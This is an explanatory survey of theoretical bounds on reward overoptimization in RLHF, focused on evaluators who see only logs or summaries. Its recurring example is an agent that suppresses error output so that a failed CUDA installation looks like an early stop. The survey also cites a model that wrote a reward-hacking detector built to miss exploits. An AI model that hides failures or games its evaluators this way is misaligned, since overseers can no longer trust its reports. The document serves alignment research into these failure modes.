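# Bounds on reward overoptimization when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

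## Reward overoptimization, divergence limits and what an evaluator sees

Reward overoptimization occurs when an AI system trained to raise a numerical score keeps raising it after the quality the score is meant to measure has begun to fall. Large language models are especially prone to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train them against a score learned from human judgements. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, and several theorems use such a limit to bound the harm an imperfect score can do. It is less clear whether those bounds hold when the system can also change what its judges see.

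### From human preferences to a score

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole reply. An agent, which carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, goes through many situations and actions in a row. Training begins with a model that can already follow instructions. This model is called the reference policy, and developers measure how much training has changed the policy by comparing it with this fixed reference.

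The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. The first produces the instruction-following model. In the second, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and another network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives every reply a single number r. In the most common design, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

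P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted preference for a reply is 50% when scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. In the third step, the model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce replies that scored well.

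This last step raises the proxy reward, which stands in for the true return, the value of what actually happened. In the simplest version, nobody reads the replies in the third step, so the reward model has to extrapolate from old comparisons to new text. The policy produces some of that text only because earlier scores pushed it toward such text.

### The score rises and quality falls

Early in training, proxy reward and true quality usually improve together. Quality then levels off, and past some point it falls while the proxy continues to climb. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimization as the stage where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model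 has become better at earning the score, but the score was the wrong objective.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but accuracy also fell in a comparison on 320 held-out questions before and after training, where 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

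The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. But an imperfect proxy does not always produce it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no harm. Errors that favour particular behaviour cause harm because training makes that behaviour more common.

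### How far the policy has moved

Penalizing distance from the reference policy makes sense if the score is reliable for ordinary behaviour and unreliable elsewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so the highway ran freely while everyone on the ramps waited. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a policy held close to human driving would have had little room to do it.

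The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(x) for the probability that the trained policy gives to outcome x, and q(x) for the probability under the reference policy. Then

KL = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

In words: draw outcomes from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become, and average. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

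χ² = Σ p(x) · ( p(x) / q(x) ) − 1

KL and χ² are both zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference policy pads 1% of its answers with needless text and the trained policy pads 50%. Training has made padding 50 times as likely and not padding 0.505 times as likely, so KL = 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln 0.505 = 1.61, and χ² = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.505 − 1 = 24.25. In the table, only the base rate (the probability that the reference policy shows the behaviour) changes.

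| Base rate of padding | Rate after training | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 24.25 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.91 | 2,499 |

The behaviour starts out a hundred times rarer in the last row than in the row before it. Chi-squared grows about a hundredfold, while KL increases by 2.3. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared partly because a KL penalty rises too slowly to prevent text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

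Neither quantity is strictly a distance. For example, swapping the two policies in the 1% case lowers KL from 1.61 to 0.64. If the reference policy gave padding zero probability, both divergences would be infinite. This rarely happens with language models because, as Wahi notes, they ordinarily give every permitted piece of text a positive probability.

A divergence limit can be a penalty or a hard cap. Training usually uses a penalty, in which the algorithm maximizes average proxy reward minus β × KL, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 include such a KL term. Theorems often use a hard cap instead, KL ≤ K, which Aouad and colleagues call a divergence budget.

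KL also gives the overoptimization curve its horizontal axis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human judges and recorded how its score changed as the policy moved. For reinforcement learning, the gain over the reference policy follows

R = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

and the constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. By this formula quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain has gone once d is e times larger, which means a KL about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons without building a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

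Sources disagree about how much the KL penalty itself helps. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve true quality. Their results suggest that the penalty mostly makes training stop closer to the initial policy.

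A small divergence is also not reassuring by itself. The legal-reasoning run had lost a third of its step-15 accuracy by step 45, when its logged KL was roughly 0.007. Training logs often average KL over tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, so the KL for a whole answer can be far larger. Anyone comparing a run with a theorem has to check which of the two the theorem uses. The direction of the change matters as well. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy that has moved away from the overrated output, to a KL of 0.280 from the starting policy, exploits the error less than a policy that has moved towards it, to a KL of only 0.013.

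For agents, the divergence can compare either the probabilities of actions at each step, as RLHF normally does, or the situations that the policy ends up in. The two comparisons agree for one reply to one prompt, but over a long series of commands, a policy can stay close to the reference policy in its actions and still end up in very different situations. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

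### What reaches the evaluator

In the standard account, the judge knows which reply is better. This assumption is reasonable when the judge sees all of the work, but it fits badly when an agent has spent an hour changing files and the judge reads only a summary.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms to describe the difference between what happens and what an evaluator sees. The state is everything that is true of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, such as which programs are on the machine, what the files contain and whether the last command worked. The observation is the part of the state that the evaluator sees, such as a log or a closing message. The belief is the set of probabilities the evaluator assigns to the different histories that could lie behind the same observations. When comparing two runs, the evaluator tends to prefer the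 one with the higher apparent return, which is the return the evaluator expects after seeing the observations. The apparent return can differ from the true return even if nobody has been careless.

Such gaps are common. Lang and colleagues mention ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model used, and those ratings may feed into later training. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in current agents, whose evaluators look mainly at the final result and don't check the reasoning, the tool use or the effects on the environment. They cite a production model that was asked to write a detector for reward hacking and produced a credible-looking prompt for it, designed to overlook subtle exploits.

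### The quiet log

Lang and colleagues' main example is much smaller. An agent working in a terminal has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its cards, which requires the drivers. The evaluator reads only a log of each command's output.

Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages. A normal attempt logs either a success or an error. With error messages discarded, a successful attempt still logs the usual confirmation, but a failed one logs nothing.

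A log that shows nothing after the drivers therefore means either that the agent never attempted CUDA or that it tried, failed, and discarded the error. A failed installation is worse than none, but the evaluator can't tell which happened, so the rating depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. One who assumes the agent stopped will rate a hidden failure much like a harmless early finish. Training then favours discarding errors, because this doesn't lower the rating when the installation works and avoids a bad rating when it fails. A very suspicious evaluator will wrongly mark down an agent that did simply stop.

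Belief manipulation is behaviour that raises the evaluator's estimate by changing what the evaluator sees rather than by improving the outcome. It requires no intention to deceive, only that training rewards one command more than another.

Most theorems about overoptimization assume that labels reflect the true outcome, perhaps with some noise. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, for example, an annotator's choice depends on the true rewards of the two responses and on chance. Lang and colleagues observe that earlier theoretical work on RLHF likewise assumes an evaluator who sees everything. This assumption, called full observability, fails in the terminal example, where the labels depend on the log. Collecting more comparisons would not help. Even a reward model that predicted the evaluator perfectly would give the hidden failure and the early finish the same score, because their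 logs are identical.

A divergence limit, however, restrains behaviour regardless of why training favours it. If the reference policy almost never discards error messages, a tight enough limit might keep that behaviour rare even though the evaluator cannot see it. It is therefore unclear whether a bound proved for an imperfect score covers a policy that changes what the scorer sees.

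## How to read a bound: what counts as true reward and what counts as error

Authors who prove bounds on overoptimization call the thing they want to protect the true reward, the golden reward or the utility. The name does not settle whether they mean what happened or what a careful judge would conclude about it. When the judge reads only a log, four questions help to work out what a given theorem protects:

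1. What does the theorem call the true reward?
2. What connects the evaluator's labels to that reward?
3. Over which behaviour does the theorem measure the error: everything the system could do, or mostly what the reference policy already does?
4. Which number does the user have to supply, and where could it come from?

When the evaluator sees only part of the outcome, a guarantee can fail in two ways. First, the partial view can make an assumption of the proof false, so the conclusion no longer follows for the true return. Second, the theorem may hold for any pair of rewards, however the labels were produced, but its formula may contain a number that can't be determined from the labels. Using the labels to fill in that number anyway produces a false guarantee, even though the theorem is correct.

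### A test case

The CUDA installation is a convenient test case once we assign numbers to it. Suppose that when the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the evaluator concludes that the agent stopped there. Suppose also that the reward model predicts this evaluator's judgments perfectly, so the proxy reward equals the apparent return and all the error comes from what the log leaves out.

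| Outcome | Log after the drivers | True return | Apparent return | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Confirmation | 1 | 1 | 60% | 65% |
| Agent stopped early | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Failure, error visible | Error | 0 | 0 | 19% | 0% |
| Failure, error discarded | Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 35% |

The reference policy attempts CUDA in 80% of runs and rarely hides a failure. The trained policy attempts it in every run and discards every error message. A quarter of its additional attempts succeed. Average apparent return rises from 0.705 to 0.825, while average true return falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Comparing how often each outcome occurs gives KL = 1.30 and χ² = 11.95. Comparing complete command histories could raise both figures but not lower them.

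### Bounds from the range and tails of a score

The simplest bound needs only the range of the error. Take the difference between proxy and true reward for every possible output, and let M be the distance from the lowest difference to the highest. The proxy gap is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. Wahi shows that

change in proxy gap ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

where the change is relative to the reference policy. The proof takes two steps. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, and switching policies cannot change the average of a quantity with range M by more than M times this distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then puts the total variation distance at no more than √(KL / 2).

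In the test case, the error is 0.5 for a hidden failure and zero for everything else, so M = 0.5 and the gap can grow by at most 0.40. It grows by 0.17, so the inequality covers hidden failures, though loosely. It covers them because the proof doesn't use labels. Wahi calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures.

The difficulty is finding M. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, we know without any evaluator that M is at most 2. But with M = 2, the bound already lets the gap grow by 1, the full length of the scale, at KL = 0.5. Getting a smaller M requires comparing the proxy with something. In the test case, comparing it with the evaluator's ratings gives M = 0, so the bound guarantees that the gap will never grow.

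A related inequality limits the score itself. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, starts from the finding that rewards in practice tend to rise with the square root of KL, and shows that this is a ceiling which no training algorithm can break. The condition is that the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values are at most about as common as under a normal distribution with variance σ². Then

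|change in average reward| ≤ √(2σ² × KL)

The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that for any positive number λ,

λ × (change in average reward) ≤ KL + ln E[ e^(λ × (reward − its mean)) ]

where the expectation and the mean are under the reference policy. Sub-Gaussian tails keep the logarithm below λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the square root. Rewards with somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to KL itself.

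The result also covers best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 16 answers can raise the average score by at most 1.92σ.

For the proxy reward, a developer can estimate σ by scoring samples from the reference policy, and it does not matter what the evaluator could see. It starts to matter when Mroueh carries the result over to the "golden" reward, the one the developer actually wants to maximize, with human evaluation as the example. For the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty, the result is

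golden gain ≤ √(2σ² × KL) − δ × KL*

KL* is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the golden reward, and δ describes how quickly the proxy comes to overestimate the golden reward as policies move away from the reference. For best-of-n, if the proxy and golden rewards never differ by more than ε, the upper bound on the golden gain is the upper bound on the proxy gain plus a term proportional to ε (1.56ε for n = 16).

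These formulas help explain why quality peaks and then drops, but they cap only how much the golden reward can improve, so they don't rule out a loss of any size. If the golden reward is a human evaluation based on logs, both formulas describe apparent return. In the test case, such an evaluation would improve by 0.12, so researchers would not see the drop in golden reward by which they usually recognize overoptimization.

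The basic inequality bounds the absolute value of a change, so applying it directly to the true return also limits how far that return can fall. Any quantity between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ no larger than 0.5, so true return in the test case can fall by at most 0.81. This limit holds even when failures are hidden, but it is useless here because the reference policy's true return is 0.70 and cannot fall below 0.

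### Bounds from how closely two rewards agree

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the idea behind their traffic example, a proxy that is reliable only for ordinary behaviour, into a bound. They measure the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the behaviour of the reference policy, and require only that it be positive. Their theorem is

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

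where σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Unlike Mroueh's ceilings, this is a floor: it limits how far true reward can fall. It applies only if the reference policy gives some probability to everything the trained policy does. The chi-squared divergence has to compare the situations that the policies reach, since Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot give such a guarantee in general.

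To prove it, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward.

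The test case comes very close to this limit. Hidden failures make up only 1% of the reference policy's runs, so the correlation between proxy and true return is 0.992. With this correlation and standard deviations of 0.394 for the proxy and 0.400 for the true return, the formula gives a maximum fall in true return of 0.0504, and the actual fall is 0.0500. The bound is this tight because training has moved the policy almost exactly towards the outcome that the proxy overrates.

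If the developer had estimated r from the evaluator's ratings instead, r would be 1, because the proxy matches those ratings perfectly. The penalty term would then vanish, and the formula would guarantee an improvement of 0.12. The small difference between 0.992 and 1 changes the sign of the bound because the formula multiplies 1 − r² by a chi-squared divergence of almost 12.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that learned rewards meet their definition, because the scores of a reward model that predicts well on the kind of behaviour it was trained on should correlate with the true reward there. They also suggest checking during training whether the bound's right-hand side is above zero, in which case true reward must have increased. Both steps rely on labels that reflect the true reward. In the test case, the check would succeed while true return was falling.

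An inflated r also weakens the penalty during training. The theorem suggests maximizing

proxy reward − σ_proxy × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.31 at r = 0.95 and 0.8 at r = 0.6, and a developer could easily confuse these two cases. Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.95 with the apparent return, which has a correlation of 0.82 with the true return. Correlations behave like cosines of angles, here 18° and 35°. In the worst case the angles add up to 53°, so the reward model's correlation with the true return is only 0.6. The penalty should then be more than two and a half times as strong as one calculated from r = 0.95.

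Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work with an angle from the start, but they use it to decide when to stop training. They describe a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the policy's average return. This makes it possible to speak of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, once one has removed the parts of each that no policy can affect. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

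(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward)

Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists, and there is no reference policy.

The proof is geometric. Moving straight along the proxy gains the most proxy reward per unit of distance. When training reaches the limits of what policies can achieve, it has to change direction and gains less. Once its direction is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy, continuing would lower some reward within θ of the proxy, and that reward might be the true one. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, as Karwowski and colleagues expect of most algorithms, stopping at this point also gives the best worst-case result of any point on the path.

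The angle and the correlation weight rare behaviour differently. If the agent in the test case can choose the four outcomes directly, the correlation of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of only 7°, because it gives hidden failures a weight of 1%. This theorem weights all four outcomes equally, which makes the angle 31°. Moving from the reference policy to the trained policy gains 0.27 of proxy reward per unit of distance, which is below the threshold of 0.37 at 31°, so the rule would have rejected the move. If the angle is estimated from the evaluator's labels, the threshold is zero and training goes ahead.

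In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments on small simulated environments, true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of cases. Using the stopping rule with the correct angle θ prevented every such decline, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or by asking experts to judge the true reward. They warn that if the estimate is too small, the result can be as bad as optimizing with no safeguard. When outcomes are hidden, more data of the same kind would not help, and expert judgement would help only if the experts saw more than the log.

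### Errors that depend on quality

The bounds so far hold however the errors and the true reward are related, but some more optimistic results hold only for some relationships. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward, which they call utility, and X is the error. They ask when a KL penalty is enough to ensure that a policy that maximizes U also does well on V. The answer depends partly on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

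A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL. For example, if the chance of a score exceeding x is 1/x³, a policy that makes scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average, at a KL of about 0.15. Making scores above 100,000 occur 0.01% of the time also adds at least 10, but the KL is only 0.0024. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x), each of these changes would require a KL of about 10.

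When the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies therefore have enormous proxy reward but diverge very little from the reference policy and have no more utility than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Their argument makes no assumptions about the labels.

Their experiments suggest that current reward models are on the safe side of this line. The scores that one open reward model gave to 16,000 outputs of a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for strings with unusually high scores found only very improbable ones. Because they are so improbable, using the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL of about 13 for a negligible gain. But these tests measure the distribution of U and give little information about which outputs have the large errors.

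In the positive half of the result, relaxing the KL penalty raises average utility without limit when utility V and error X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Error and utility must also be independent, a condition that appears in the discussion but not in the printed theorem. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the reference probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). If error is independent of utility, the e^(X/β) factor affects good and bad outputs alike, while the e^(V/β) factor steadily shifts the policy towards good ones as β falls.

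Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, and hidden failures show one reason why. An agent has something to hide only when a run has gone badly. In the test case, the proxy is exactly right about successful installations and early stops, and it overestimates only runs with a true return of zero. More generally, if apparent and true return both lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator can overestimate a run by at most one minus its true return, so the largest overestimates are possible only where utility is lowest.

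A counterexample in the same paper shows that independence cannot be replaced by the weaker condition that the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for outputs with utility above 1 or below −1, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the rest. Selecting for higher and higher scores then mostly selects mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average utility tends to 0. By direct calculation it tends to 1, because the better mediocre outputs need a smaller error to reach a high score, but in either case it stops improving. Hidden failures do not satisfy even the weaker condition, since the evaluator overestimates failed runs on average.

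Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between error and quality to explain the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured. If reward models have light tails and the error were independent of quality, quality should have kept rising. So a developer whose agent can hide failures cannot rely on this part of the theory, because the theorem's independence assumption is false in that case and no choice of input makes it true.

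### When the proof relies on the labels

Guarantees about learning from preference data depend on the labels more directly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier for the predicted preference, with the true reward r* in place of the reward model's score. It defines a policy's return J as its average r*. The reward that generates the labels is therefore, by assumption, the same one that the theorem's guarantee covers.

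Their algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods mentioned earlier that need no separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio z between an answer's new and old probability, and χPO replaces ln z with z + ln z. This small change adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. With n comparisons and a well-chosen penalty strength, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − p that

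J(comparison policy) − J(trained policy) ≲ V·e^(2R) × √( C × ln(N/p) / n )

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". R is the largest possible reward, V is an upper limit on the differences between the rewards implied by the policies under consideration, and N is the number of those policies. C equals 1 + χ² for the comparison policy, which can be any policy. The guarantee weakens as the comparison policy behaves less like the reference policy.

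The proof has three steps. First, fitting the labels makes the learned reward differences between answers accurate on average for pairs that the reference policy produces, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Second, for any other policy, the average error is at most about the square root of the product of that squared error and 1 + χ². Third, the trained policy maximizes its own implied reward minus the penalties, and the chi-squared penalty is large enough to offset any overestimate in that reward. Only the error on the comparison policy remains, so C in the formula does not depend on the trained policy.

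In this setting, error comes from a lack of data. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with two answers that the reference policy gives so rarely that the dataset may contain neither. If it contains neither, two reward functions that disagree about which answer is excellent and which is worthless fit the data equally well. If the learner picks the wrong function, DPO either puts a lot of probability on the worthless answer or needs a penalty so strong that it learns little. χPO limits how much probability it puts on that answer because the answer is rare under the reference policy. More comparisons would resolve the question for both methods, since the two answers would eventually appear in the data.

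More comparisons do not correct for a partial view. If the evaluator's choices follow the same formula, but with apparent return in place of r*, the proof still works, and its conclusion is now about average apparent return. The policy that always hides failures has C = 12.95, which is high but finite, so with enough comparisons the theorem guarantees an apparent return close to 0.825 or better. Unless the agent can foresee which attempts will fail, it can only reach that return by attempting every installation and hiding every failure. The theorem would then guarantee that training finds the policy with the lower true return.

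Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation bound holds for the true return, and a developer who somehow knew r could rely on it. Huang and colleagues' theorem has no input that a developer could correct. Its conclusion applies to whatever reward produced the labels, which is the apparent return when the labels come from logs.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly keeps the same premise. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favours high scores. They bound how far it falls short of the best possible policy when the score is only an estimate of the true reward. Their measure of the estimation error is

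(1/β) × ln E[ e^(β × (true reward − proxy reward)²) ]

averaged over answers from the reference policy. For β near zero this is the mean squared error, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error. In the test case it rises from 0.0025 to 0.25, since a small β gives hidden failures little weight and a large β a great deal. Aminian and colleagues assume only that this quantity is finite, and note that in practice one would fit the proxy either to human preferences or to samples of the true reward. With a partial view these are different things. Measured against the evaluator's ratings, the error in the test case would be zero for every β.

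Among the 2026 bounds, Wahi's inequality avoids the premise by leaving M to the user. Aouad and colleagues adopt the premise, since their annotators respond to true rewards. None of these three papers models an evaluator who sees only part of the outcome.

The table puts the four questions to each result, with a last column for what remains when an agent can hide outcomes.

| Result | What it calls true reward | Link from labels to true reward | Where it measures error | What the user supplies | With hidden outcomes |
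|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahi | Intended task reward | None needed | All possible outputs | Range M of the error | Still true; labels do not give M |
| Mroueh | "Golden" reward, such as human evaluation | Proxy approximates the golden reward | Policy optimal for the golden reward (δ) or all outputs (ε) | σ, and δ or ε | Still true, but only a ceiling; labels give σ for the proxy, not δ or ε |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The designer's unknown reward | A learned proxy should correlate with it | Reference policy's behaviour | Correlation r | Still true; labels give r for apparent return |
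| Karwowski and colleagues | Unknown reward within an angle of the proxy | None in the theorem | All states and actions, regardless of how common they are | Angle θ | Still true; labels give θ for apparent return |
| Kwa and colleagues, light tails | Utility V | None; proxy is V plus error | Reference policy's outputs | Light tails and independence | Fails, because error depends on utility |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward r* that generates the labels | Bradley–Terry choices based on r* | Pairs of answers from the reference policy | Number of labels, C, limits on rewards | Holds only for apparent return |
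| Aminian and colleagues | True reward function | Proxy fitted to preferences or to true rewards | Reference policy's answers | Size of the estimation error | Labels give the error for apparent return |

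## How to model an evaluator who sees only part of the outcome

Most of the bounds in the previous section still hold when an agent can hide outcomes, but a user can't get the inputs to those bounds from the evaluator's labels. To see what is missing, we need a model of how an evaluator who sees only part of the outcome chooses a label. Lang and colleagues build one from the states, observations and beliefs introduced earlier.

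### From an outcome to a label

A run is a sequence of states, and its true return G is the sum of their rewards, with later rewards discounted if the designer chooses. The policy sees every state in full, but the evaluator sees only the output of an observation function O, such as a log.

The belief B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to run s after seeing log o. An evaluator could calculate it with Bayes' rule, starting from a guess about how the agent behaves and knowledge of how the machine responds to commands. But the model only requires that the probabilities add up to 1, so it also covers beliefs that come from habit or misunderstanding. The apparent return of a run is the average true return under this belief:

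G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible runs s′.

Lang and colleagues' version of the CUDA task has larger payoffs than the test case in the previous section and includes a penalty for hiding a failure. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the payoff, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further r, because the user would rather know about it. Let r be 10, and suppose that an evaluator who sees nothing after the drivers thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure. We call this probability the evaluator's suspicion, which was zero in the earlier test case.

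| Outcome | Log after the drivers | True return G | Apparent return G_obs | Observation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Confirmation | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent stopped early | Nothing | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Failure, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Failure, error discarded | Nothing | −14 | −0.5 | +13.5 |

The evaluator values a silent log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−14) = −0.5, whatever happened. This is 1.5 too low for an agent that stopped early and 13.5 too high for one that hid a failure.

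Finally, the evaluator chooses between two runs according to the formula that reward models use, with apparent returns in place of scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (G_obs(A) − G_obs(B))))

The number k describes how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better. Economists and computer scientists call such choices Boltzmann-rational. With k = 1, this evaluator prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 97% of the time. An evaluator who saw both outcomes in full would make that choice about once in 22,000 comparisons.

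### What ordinary training maximizes

Standard RLHF treats each label as a judgement of the whole run. Lang and colleagues ask what it would learn from such labels if it had an unlimited number of them. Choose any run s₀ as a fixed point of comparison. The labels then reveal the probability P that the evaluator prefers another run s to s₀, and inverting the choice formula gives

ln( P / (1 − P) ) / k = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s₀)

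The learner treats the left-hand side as a difference in true return. Since s₀ is fixed, the return function it infers equals G_obs plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

A policy's true return J is the average of G over the runs it produces, and its apparent return J_obs is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that, if the observations are deterministic, a policy is optimal according to RLHF with infinite data when it maximizes J_obs. Training therefore favors a higher J only where J and J_obs agree. The conclusion also holds for direct preference optimization.

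### Two errors in one score

With a finite number of labels, the proxy reward also differs from the apparent return. For any run, the total error splits into two parts:

proxy reward − true return = (proxy reward − apparent return) + (apparent return − true return)

Reward-model error occurs when the reward model mispredicts the evaluator, and observation error occurs when the evaluator misjudges the outcome. More labels reduce only the reward-model error.

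Suppose a developer uses comparisons between hidden and visible failures to estimate how much better or worse a hidden failure is. With k = 1, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.19 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.019 after 100,000. More comparisons make the developer more certain of an answer with the wrong sign, because the estimate converges to the difference in apparent return, which is +3.5, while the difference in true return is −10.

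*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same division for raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference behave like noise and average out as the dataset grows, but if most raters shift in the same direction, the effect remains after averaging, even when the raters work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test, but the same statistics apply to evaluators who see only part of the outcome. Raters who read the same incomplete log all lack the same information, so checking whether they agree would not expose the error.

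Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a bound with a similar structure for a different problem. In their setting, the learner has the partial view and infers the hidden states using an imperfect model of its surroundings. One term of their bound shrinks to zero as the number of human comparisons grows. Another depends on the accuracy of the learner's model, and more comparisons don't change it. A third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. An evaluator's mistaken belief plays much the same role as the learner's mistaken model, except that the developer cannot inspect the belief directly.

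### Looking better while doing worse

Observation error can have either sign, and the sign matters for what training does with it. For a single run, Lang and colleagues define

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy's average overestimation and underestimation are the averages over its runs. Two kinds of failure follow, each defined relative to a comparison policy:

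- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher apparent return than the comparison policy, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower true return than the comparison policy, and the evaluator underestimates it less.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving the evaluator an accurate picture is normally good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student instead spent the full hour going through every detail, the advisor would be better informed, but they would have no time to plan.

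Their central result, Theorem 4.5, concerns two policies. The first is optimal for the apparent return but not the true return, and the second is optimal for the true return but not the apparent return. Relative to the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

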